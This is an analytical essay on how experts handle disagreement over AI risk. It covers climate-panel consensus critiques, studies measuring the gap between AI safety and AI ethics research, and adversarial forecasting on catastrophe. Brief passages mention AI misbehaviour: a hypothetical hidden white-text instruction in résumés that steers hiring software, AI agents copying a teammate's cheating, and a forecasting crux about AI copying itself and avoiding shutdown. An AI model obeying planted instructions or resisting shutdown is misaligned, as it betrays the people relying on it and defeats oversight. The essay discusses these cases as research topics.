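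Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that this emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, which reprints much of the article, points out that West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, yet the summary did not mention it. The top of the new range was also lower than in the panel's previous report, so the danger seemed to have shrunk just as satellites and field studies showed the ice moving faster. The full chapters explained the limits of the models, but Oppenheimer and colleagues thought these caveats were often "cryptic or lost entirely" in the summaries that policymakers read.

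They compared this with research on the ozone layer. Before 1985, most researchers discounted the chemical reactions that turned out to cause the ozone hole, and left them out of nearly all their models.

A letter in reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. The objection has some merit, because the panel had warned, in a passage that RealClimate (2007) quotes, that changes in ice flow could increase future sea-level rise and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude". The panel disclosed the gap, but it put a precise range next to a warning without a number, and people tend to remember the range.

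Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested filling the gap in other ways, by extrapolating from observations or asking ice specialists for their estimates. They also wanted more short reports on particular dangers, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts".

Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later interviewed people involved in the 2007 report. They concluded that new evidence had made the authors less certain about West Antarctica, but that the choice of authors and how they worked together in their groups had also mattered (abstract in Curry 2012, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*).

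The IPCC has since changed how it presents sea-level rise. Its 2013 report included faster ice flow in the projections, and in 2019 it published a special report on the oceans and ice. Its 2021 report gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, though it had low confidence in that projection. An engineer designing a sea wall can use both figures. The criticism may not have caused these changes, because ice-sheet models also improved a great deal in those years.

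The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident resembles one of the proposed remedies. It was a short report on a single event and took weeks or months, while the 2026 safety report, released in February, covered only evidence published before December 2025.

### Advice with conditions attached

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, made a more general proposal in *Keep it complex* (2010). He wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, setting out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and stating the assumptions and values behind each. Stirling cites 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many give very narrow ranges of uncertainty or none, but their results differ so widely that together they can support almost any ranking of the technologies.

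Plural advice from the power grid experts would include the whole table except the bottom row, with reasons. B might say they would change their mind if a test broke the safeguards, and C might say they would if early signs of the capability appeared. An official could then pay for the test now and prepare measures to use if the signs appear. The majority's three verdicts would not help the official plan either step.

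When Stirling and colleagues mapped the views of leading advisers on genetically modified crops in this way, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But he says Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, immediately saw the value of laying out the alternatives. That is one minister's reaction, and Stirling had a stake in how the work was received. In the Grantham Centre for Sustainable Futures' *Keep it complex*, a researcher reports that colleagues had mixed reactions to the proposal and that its methods may not give policymakers clear answers.

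Stirling's better reply is the example of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. Its reports explain why members recommended different rates, yet the committee still sets one rate, so public disagreement does not prevent a decision. But the committee has the power to decide and can change the rate at its next meeting. A minister who receives three opinions on whether to allow a dangerous AI model has to choose between them, and may not be able to undo the choice once people have downloaded the model.

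Plural advice also needs a test for which interpretations are reasonable. Without one, a company could pay for a favourable opinion and demand equal space for it. Stirling's conditions help somewhat, because a paid expert would also have to state assumptions that others could check. Somebody would still have to reject opinions that the evidence contradicts, and that person would have some of the power Bengio has now.

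### Which procedures keep dissent visible

Dissent is lost most completely before the writing starts, when somebody chooses a report's subjects and authors, because experts whose subject is left out have no passage to object to. Later, if everyone must accept the text, whatever is in dispute gets cut. If the chair rules on a dispute, the losing argument gets cut unless the loser may publish it. Phrases such as "some experts" and "others" keep an argument in the text but don't show who makes it or how many agree.

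The procedures that work best attach reasons or numbers to identifiable views. The safety report already does this for groups of forecasters, and it states the assumptions that divide economists. It could do the same for loss of control by asking its writers and senior advisers for estimates and for the evidence that would change their minds. It could also let them publish signed objections, as government nominees may. The main objections could go in the summary, because the climate panel's caveats did little good in the chapters.

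Some experts may not want to sign. Stirling says the minutes of a 2003 British review of genetically modified crops recorded covert attempts to damage his career. An expert who works for an AI company or depends on its funding might also fear career damage. Anonymous estimates would protect such people, provided the secretariat checked who had given them and the report described each group's background and interests.

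## Proposals to join AI safety and AI ethics

Some researchers want AI safety and AI ethics to work on shared problems or even merge into one field. This goes further than a consensus report, whose experts only have to agree on a text. One team has measured how far apart the fields are by looking at who writes papers together, and another by looking at what the papers are about.

### Who works with whom

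Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "racial bias" for ethics, and had a language model remove those mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Fewer than 10% of these matched keywords from both fields' lists, and the rest matched keywords from only one.

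Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, but their method probably exaggerates the divide. They label authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people look more alike. By these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, since it would have to be both. The 17% of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned these authors to one side. Mixed authors make up 51% of those with at least two papers.

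Their comparison of papers avoids this problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and 71% of the links join papers from the same field. If authors ignored the boundary between the fields, the figure would be about half, because the fields have almost equal numbers of papers. So the divide is real, but smaller than it appears from the 83% figure.

Roytburg and Miller also state that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their table covers authors, not papers. It shows that 88% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, which has little to do with safety or ethics.

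A table in the paper's appendix shows that 24% of pairs of safety researchers are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 17% of pairs with one researcher from each field and 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. The mixed pairs are connected less often than expected by chance (21.5%), but still more often than pairs of ethics researchers.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers are all those published at the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no such conferences, so they started with an earlier collection of safety papers and added papers from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They listed 60 risks that ethics papers discuss and 56 that safety papers discuss. One of them sorted every paper by its title and abstract, once using its own field's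 list and once using both lists, to see which papers fitted the other field's categories.

Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, and safety papers with badly specified systems. Safety researchers almost never involve the people a system affects in designing it, and ethics researchers do not monitor models by reading their written reasoning. But both fields study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and the difficulty of understanding what a model does. Their abstracts have become more similar over the years, mostly because the wording of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be partly because researchers use the same AI writing tools.

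The two studies draw the line between the fields differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as ethics if it is presented at an ethics conference. Roytburg and Miller could count the same paper as safety because "jailbreaking" is on their list of safety terms. "Explainability" is on that list too, so they might count a paper on how to explain a rejection to a job applicant as safety.

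Roytburg and Miller leave out preprints, where much of the newest safety research appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had only one person sort the papers, so, as with the AI Risk Repository, nobody knows whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The two studies' main results are still compatible, because researchers can study the same subjects without working together.

### One discipline, or two that cooperate

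Roytburg and Miller want the fields to become "a coherent discipline". They propose three steps:

- shared benchmarks, for example one that requires a model to resist jailbreaking and also treat groups fairly
- conferences with joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and with reviewers from both fields
- research that combines methods, such as using safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model to audit it for bias

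Some proponents of joining AI safety and AI ethics think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields' subjects overlap so much. But this overlap is poor evidence of agreement, since people can disagree about the same subject. They also call control and justice "profoundly complementary", and Flood and Jackson made the same claim about management methods.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the fields can deal with their differences:

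- **Radical confrontation:** Each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions, but often turns into personal attacks and drives away newcomers.
- **Disengagement:** Researchers refuse to discuss the differences, for instance by saying that they only do technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** They share conferences and divide the labour. One team handles fairness and another handles alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact.
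- **Critical bridging:** They work together on problems they share and map the disagreements that remain.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, which resembles Gregory's discordant pluralism but starts from particular research problems. It includes structured disagreement, which forecasters of AI risk have also tried. They concede that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would weaken regulation. They also set aside differences that may be impossible to reconcile, so their data can be used to identify where bridging might be possible, but not to estimate how often it would fail.

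A funder could test which plan is better by recruiting researchers from both fields who are willing to collaborate, assigning half of them at random to joint teams, and letting the others work within their own field. Before and after a year of this work, all the researchers would say how they would divide a budget between bias and loss of control, and which of ten draft laws they support. If joint work brought the answers much closer together, that would support Roytburg and Miller's view that the barriers are mainly social. If the joint teams did better research but disagreed as much as before, critical bridging would be the more realistic aim. The funder would have to collect the answers anonymously, because junior researchers might otherwise repeat their team leader's views.

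### The same tool for different ends

Both studies name transparency as a shared problem. Both fields use counterfactual explanations, which researchers find by changing an input until the output changes. One might show that hiring software would have recommended the same applicant with two more years of experience. Both fields also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret.

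Suppose part of a firm's hiring model becomes active whenever a résumé mentions a women's college, and lowers the applicant's score. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher would need the same tool and want the same repair, though the first would see discrimination and the second would see a model pursuing something other than what the firm asked for.

They may want opposite things when somebody is trying to cheat. Imagine that some applicants hide an instruction in their résumés, in white text on a white background, telling the software to recommend them. The firm installs a filter that rejects suspicious résumés. A safety researcher would want to keep its workings secret, so that cheats cannot evade it. An ethics researcher would want to publish them, so that an honest applicant who has been rejected can see why and appeal. With 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 cheat, the results might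 look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Secret filter | Published filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught, out of 100 | 90 | 45 |
| Honest applicants wrongly rejected, out of 9,900 | 99 | 10 |

More than half of the people the secret filter rejects are honest. Publishing the filter spares 89 of these honest applicants and lets 45 more cheats through. A shared benchmark could include all four numbers, but the firm would still have to decide how many cheats to accept for each honest applicant it spares.

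Working together might still help. The firm could let an independent examiner inspect the filter and hear appeals, which might protect most honest applicants without showing cheats how the filter works. That would narrow the researchers' disagreement to whether applicants should have to trust an examiner whose reasons they can't check.

### Is there a real conflict?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, thinks the two fields should be allies. His paper *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) argues that the perceived conflict over attention and resources is "based mostly on misunderstandings". The pool may grow, though people assume it is fixed. If ethics has 60 of 100 units of attention and the total stays at 100, ethics loses one unit for every unit that safety gains. If alarm about safety raises the total to 150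 and ethics gets half, ethics has 75 units.

In a 2024 draft of the chapter, Häggström cites two early pieces of evidence. Grunewald found that attention to AI ethics grew substantially in 2023, after two widely publicised letters about the dangers of advanced AI. Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of work on ethical problems. The participants were students, according to the summary on the AI Safety Fundamentals website. Häggström calls neither study conclusive, and both are mainly about attention and attitudes, while a funder with a fixed yearly budget still has to choose between safety and ethics work.

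Häggström also accepts that much depends on whether AI could really threaten human survival. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called that danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She and Häggström understand each other well enough but disagree on the factual question of whether the danger is real. If Whittaker is right, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, and if Häggström is right, doing so could be disastrous.

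An essay reposted by OODA Loop says that calling the divide between AI safety and AI ethics a "schism" is ahistorical. The objection is reasonable, since the two began as separate fields. But the essay also describes fears of AI destroying humanity as inspired by fantasies, and the fields' history can't show whether that is true.

"AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 article in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, has another disagreement in its title. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, summarises it as an argument for studying AI within the social systems around it rather than taking a narrow technical approach. Hiring software that does exactly what the firm wants is safe on the firm's terms, but an applicant might want it to do something else, and better engineering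 would not settle whose wishes it should follow.

Lazar also helped to organise a meeting of safety and ethics researchers in November 2023, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. Sociotechnical AI safety is an obvious candidate for joining the fields, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded it from their comparison because they found it unclear what the term means in practice.

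One could also define AI safety broadly enough to include AI ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses the view that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Research on biased hiring would then be safety research. That might help an ethics researcher apply for a safety grant, but the funder would still have to decide how much to spend on bias.

### Dismissals from the safety side

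Häggström expected researchers in each field to tell the other to stop distracting people, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethics. From the safety side, he cites an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Geoffrey Hinton's statement that AI replacing humanity is a more serious threat than bias, though Hinton added that bias also needs urgent attention. Häggström says the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethics research itself. But he is on the safety side himself, and researchers can neglect a field without insulting it. The near absence of affected people from the design of safety research may be a sign of such neglect.

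Roytburg and Miller describe a more serious criticism of ethics research, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for engineers to act on. Some are. But a demand that a firm publish its interview rates by race is specific, and safety researchers have vague goals of their own. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, points out that "promoting human values" means almost nothing on its face, because values such as liberty and equality can conflict. (This is John P. Nelson, not Lazar's co-author.)

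### When origins replace an answer

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more sweeping attack on AI safety. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most members of these movements expect technology to transform humanity or want to protect humanity's long-term future. Gebru and Torres's paper traces the effort to build artificial general intelligence to these movements and to eugenics. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres says that AI's "boosters" and "doomers" share origins in these movements.

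In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of Torres's argument. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, but both assume that AI will largely determine humanity's future. Knowing about such shared premises may help outsiders. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as holding them all, though many people worry about AI without wanting to colonise space.

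Brennan is less clear about what the two sides disagree on. She first says the disagreement is "about factual matters", such as whether AI might cause extinction within 30 years, but later says it is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". If it is about both, it can't be exclusively about utopia. This matters because evidence could settle a dispute about extinction more easily than one about utopia.

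Origins matter when someone's word is the evidence. Suppose members of a movement would warn of disaster with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the danger was real. Their warning would then be no evidence either way, and a listener should ignore it. But their experiments can still be good evidence. People who have never heard of cosmism can repeat Vaid's test of whether AI agents copy a teammate's cheating and check the result.

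A history can also show where to look for unexamined assumptions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the culture of AI safety back to cybernetics and transhumanism, and connects it with the idea that the danger lies in the machine itself, separate from how people use it. A reader can then ask whether that idea is true, but a critic who stops at the history leaves the question unanswered. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reports Gebru's 2023 statement that Yoshua Bengio had fully aligned himself with the TESCREAL bundle. She cited his writing about "rogue AI" and his references to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Those references show whom Bengio reads, but they don't establish whether an AI could go rogue.

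One way to check a critique of a belief is to delete everything about where the belief came from and see whether any argument against it remains. Gebru and Torres's paper passes at least in part because, according to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, it also argues that nobody can build a system safely if its uses are undefined. This is a serious engineering argument, since bridge designers know what loads a bridge must carry. Developers could reply that hospitals and firms can test a general model for each specific use, but they would have to show that such tests catch the important failures.

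In his essay, Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting the end of Hinton's statement, where Hinton said that bias needs urgent attention. That is a fair complaint about evidence. But Häggström also suggests that ethicists dismiss existential risk because they have repeated jokes about science fiction too often, or because their politics make it hard to imagine a disaster that strikes everyone equally. He labels this as speculation and argues for the risk first. He justifies the speculation by saying that these critics rarely offer good arguments, but the one panel debate he gives as a typical example is too little to show that good arguments don't exist.

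### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" to describe how people can agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. For example, people can support the same law to protect an endangered species because they value the species for its own sake, because it keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might one day provide a medicine. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI, proposing that people concerned with near-term and long-term risks cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate views.

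AI safety and AI ethics researchers can support the same policy without agreeing on why. In most lists of AI principles, by contrast, people agree on a word such as "justice" but not on what to do. For example, both fields could support a law that requires companies to report serious AI incidents within 15 days. Ethics researchers might want it so that victims can seek compensation, and safety researchers might want it because small failures may be early signs of larger ones.

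Such an agreement can break down in several ways:

- **The details depend on the reasons.** Somebody has to decide which systems the law covers. Safety researchers might choose the 20 most capable models, and ethics researchers 2,000 simpler programs that make decisions about jobs and loans. An agency that can supervise only 500 systems can't satisfy both.
- **One side loses its reason.** If good audits showed that hiring software had stopped discriminating, some ethics researchers might no longer think the reports were worth the cost.
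- **The sides judge the results differently.** After three years the agency may have 400 reports of unfair decisions and none of a model evading control. Ethics researchers could call that a success, while safety researchers would not know whether such incidents were rare or companies had failed to notice them.
- **A new case arises.** If a model tries to escape from a test and fails, officials may have to consult the law's purpose to decide whether that is an incident, and the two sides never agreed on a purpose.

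Nelson thinks that people with conflicting interests can agree about AI ethics only on "the tamest of terms", and mentions the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. As Häggström notes, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and kept racing to develop AI. They could easily do both because the statement does not commit anyone to a particular measure.

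Before announcing an agreement on incident reports, each side could separately write down which systems the law should cover, what the penalty should be, and how it would decide five difficult cases. The two sides could then bargain over the answers that differ while both still have something to offer. The agency's officials will have to answer any question left open according to their own view of what the law is for.

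## Adversarial collaboration between forecasters of AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. They don't have to end up agreeing. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The two sides' median forecasts differed 250-fold at the start and were still far apart at the end. But the institute kept their figures separate, so people can now compare some forecasts of this kind with events.

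### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to get AI experts and superforecasters to persuade each other about AI risk. The two groups had failed to do this in a shorter, less intensive forecasting tournament the year before the attempt. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments, and others suspected that the experts rarely talked to thoughtful sceptics.

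The project recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven participants concerned about AI risk, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls with members of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

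The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but little of that change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

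Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. But one reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that group had put first, that human survival requires many things to go right.

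The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader objected that this is a general difference in outlook only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects, and otherwise may be special pleading for a favourite idea. Researchers could check by asking both groups to judge many-step theoretical arguments unrelated to AI.

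Scholars in other fields rarely abandon their theories after adversarial collaborations either. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

The original gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, an eightfold difference. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project, also recommended some of the concerned participants. A different group of eleven might have been easier or harder to persuade.

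### How to score a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030. To score one, a participant estimates how likely the event is, how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations, each about a different event with a 20% chance of happening:

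| | Risk of catastrophe now | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned participant's expected future forecast is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, the same as the current forecast. The two must match, because people who expect to become less worried on average should already be less worried. The score therefore depends on how far the forecast would move in either direction. Here it would fall by 18.8 points or rise by 4.7, for an expected move of about 7.5 points.

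Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with what the participant would learn from an oracle who revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The comparison works in bits, the unit Myrvold used to measure unification. A person who gives an event the probability *p* has this much uncertainty about it:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The concerned participant starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty and expects to have 0.77 after learning the answer to the crux, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle, which would remove all the uncertainty. The sceptic's crux is about 9% as informative. At least half of each group had a crux at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

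A question can move two people without bringing them closer together. Suppose they are asked whether an independent group will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. These are two invented pairs:

| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, concerned | 30% | 20% | 27% | 17% |
| Pair 1, sceptic | 30% | 1% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
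| Pair 2, concerned | 60% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Pair 2, sceptic | 10% | 1% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

Both pairs are 19 points apart. The first pair would end up 24.6 points apart if the group found the ability and 16.6 if it didn't, which averages 19 when weighted by the probability of each result. The expected gap always stays the same if two people agree on how likely the event is and the same person stays more worried either way. The second pair would end up 17.6 or 13.6 points apart, so they get closer whatever happens. They disagree about what the group will find, and whoever is more surprised by the result moves further.

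The best crux in the project was much like this one. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect them, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

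Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned group's were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The forecasters may have been deferring to their peers, or they may have reasonably believed that respected colleagues would change their minds only if they had learned something new.

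These scores depend on people knowing how they would react to an event, which is hard to check because only one of the two outcomes happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge even for AI forecasters, which now match the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute could partly check the scores by asking the original 22 participants whether the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents changed their estimates. That incident is closer to the demonstration sceptics wanted than any theoretical argument is, though it isn't the same as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

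### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

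That question allowed more time than the main one and included more kinds of harm. Answers to a separate question suggest that the extra time mattered a lot. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still far apart, at 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The concerned group also gave 2045 as the date when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450.

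Agreement about the next thousand years would not much help someone planning for the next thirty. But the dates show that many sceptics expected the dangerous period to come later rather than never.

### The average of 20% and 0.12%

An official who wants one number could take the arithmetic mean of the final medians, which is (20 + 0.12) / 2, or about 10%. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds are 0.25 for 20% and about 0.0012 for 0.12%, so their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 0.0012), or about 0.017, which is a probability of about 1.7%.

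The first answer is six times the second only because the formulas differ. A third method, taking the median of all 22 forecasts, gives 2.2%. This is halfway between the sceptics' highest forecast, 2%, and the concerned group's lowest, 2.4%, and doesn't reflect how far apart the other forecasts are.

None of these figures represents either group's views, just as the majority's verdicts in the discursive dilemma matched no single expert's views. An average also hides the METR crux, which shows that a good test for self-copying could change minds on both sides.

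A single probability also doesn't show how much people don't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. If you report only the midpoint, nobody can tell that looking at the other sides would help. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly this kind of ignorance, and recommends mathematical methods that keep the lower and upper figures separate.

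### When pooling forecasts works

Whether to average forecasts depends partly on whether the forecasters have seen the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two people each see one toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the average of 2/3 is right, but if they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is 3/4.

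Forecasters with separate evidence should move their average further from the starting point, which is called extremizing. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that ordinary averages are under-confident when people rely on very different information, and that teams that work closely together need little correction. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration had spent two months discussing the same arguments. They mostly disagreed about how to interpret those arguments, and no averaging formula can determine which interpretation is right.

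Pooling forecasts works well on many questions whose outcomes later become known. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. However, it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. A study of about a million questions found that events generally happened about as often as pooled forecasts implied, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)).

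A forecasting team's accuracy can depend more on who is included than on how many are. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs almost tied with the professionals, finishing 0.26 points per question behind, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12 points behind.

Averaging also can't correct an error everyone shares. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so any average of the two would have been too low.

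### What forecasters got wrong

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had on average assigned a 9.7% probability to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. If the institute had published only a pooled forecast, nobody could have seen which group was less accurate. But across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

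In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a further 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but it scored 94% by September.

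Todd's comparison depends on which forecasts he chose, and the people in it are not the 22 from 2023. He also reports that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now, so forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how quickly it changes the economy.

Superforecasters have since come to expect a larger impact from AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for predictions. At first, superforecasters most often compared AI's likely impact by 2040 to that of credit cards. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 their most common comparison was electricity. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier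 than the experts do. Events brought the two groups' views of AI progress closer together, whereas months of argument in 2022 and 2023 had done little to narrow their disagreement about catastrophe.

Even these forecasts can become outdated quickly. In the spring survey, experts and superforecasters expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes. The wording of questions also matters. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report on the panel's early results after readers found an error in how a question was framed.

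None of this shows who is right about catastrophe. Both groups in 2023 expected very capable AI by 2100, but disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Faster progress weakens a sceptic's case if that case relied on slow change, but someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep control. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who did well on the first 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than those who did badly.

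In the panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). If the institute repeats that question, it can see whether people who come to agree about AI's abilities also come to agree about its dangers.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to spread gradually. In November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both teams. Nicholas Carlini organised the effort and wrote the first draft.

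They found eleven points of agreement. Five are mostly about what will happen. For example, they agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade, that it probably won't arrive before 2029, and that AI may still fail then at simple tasks such as booking a flight.

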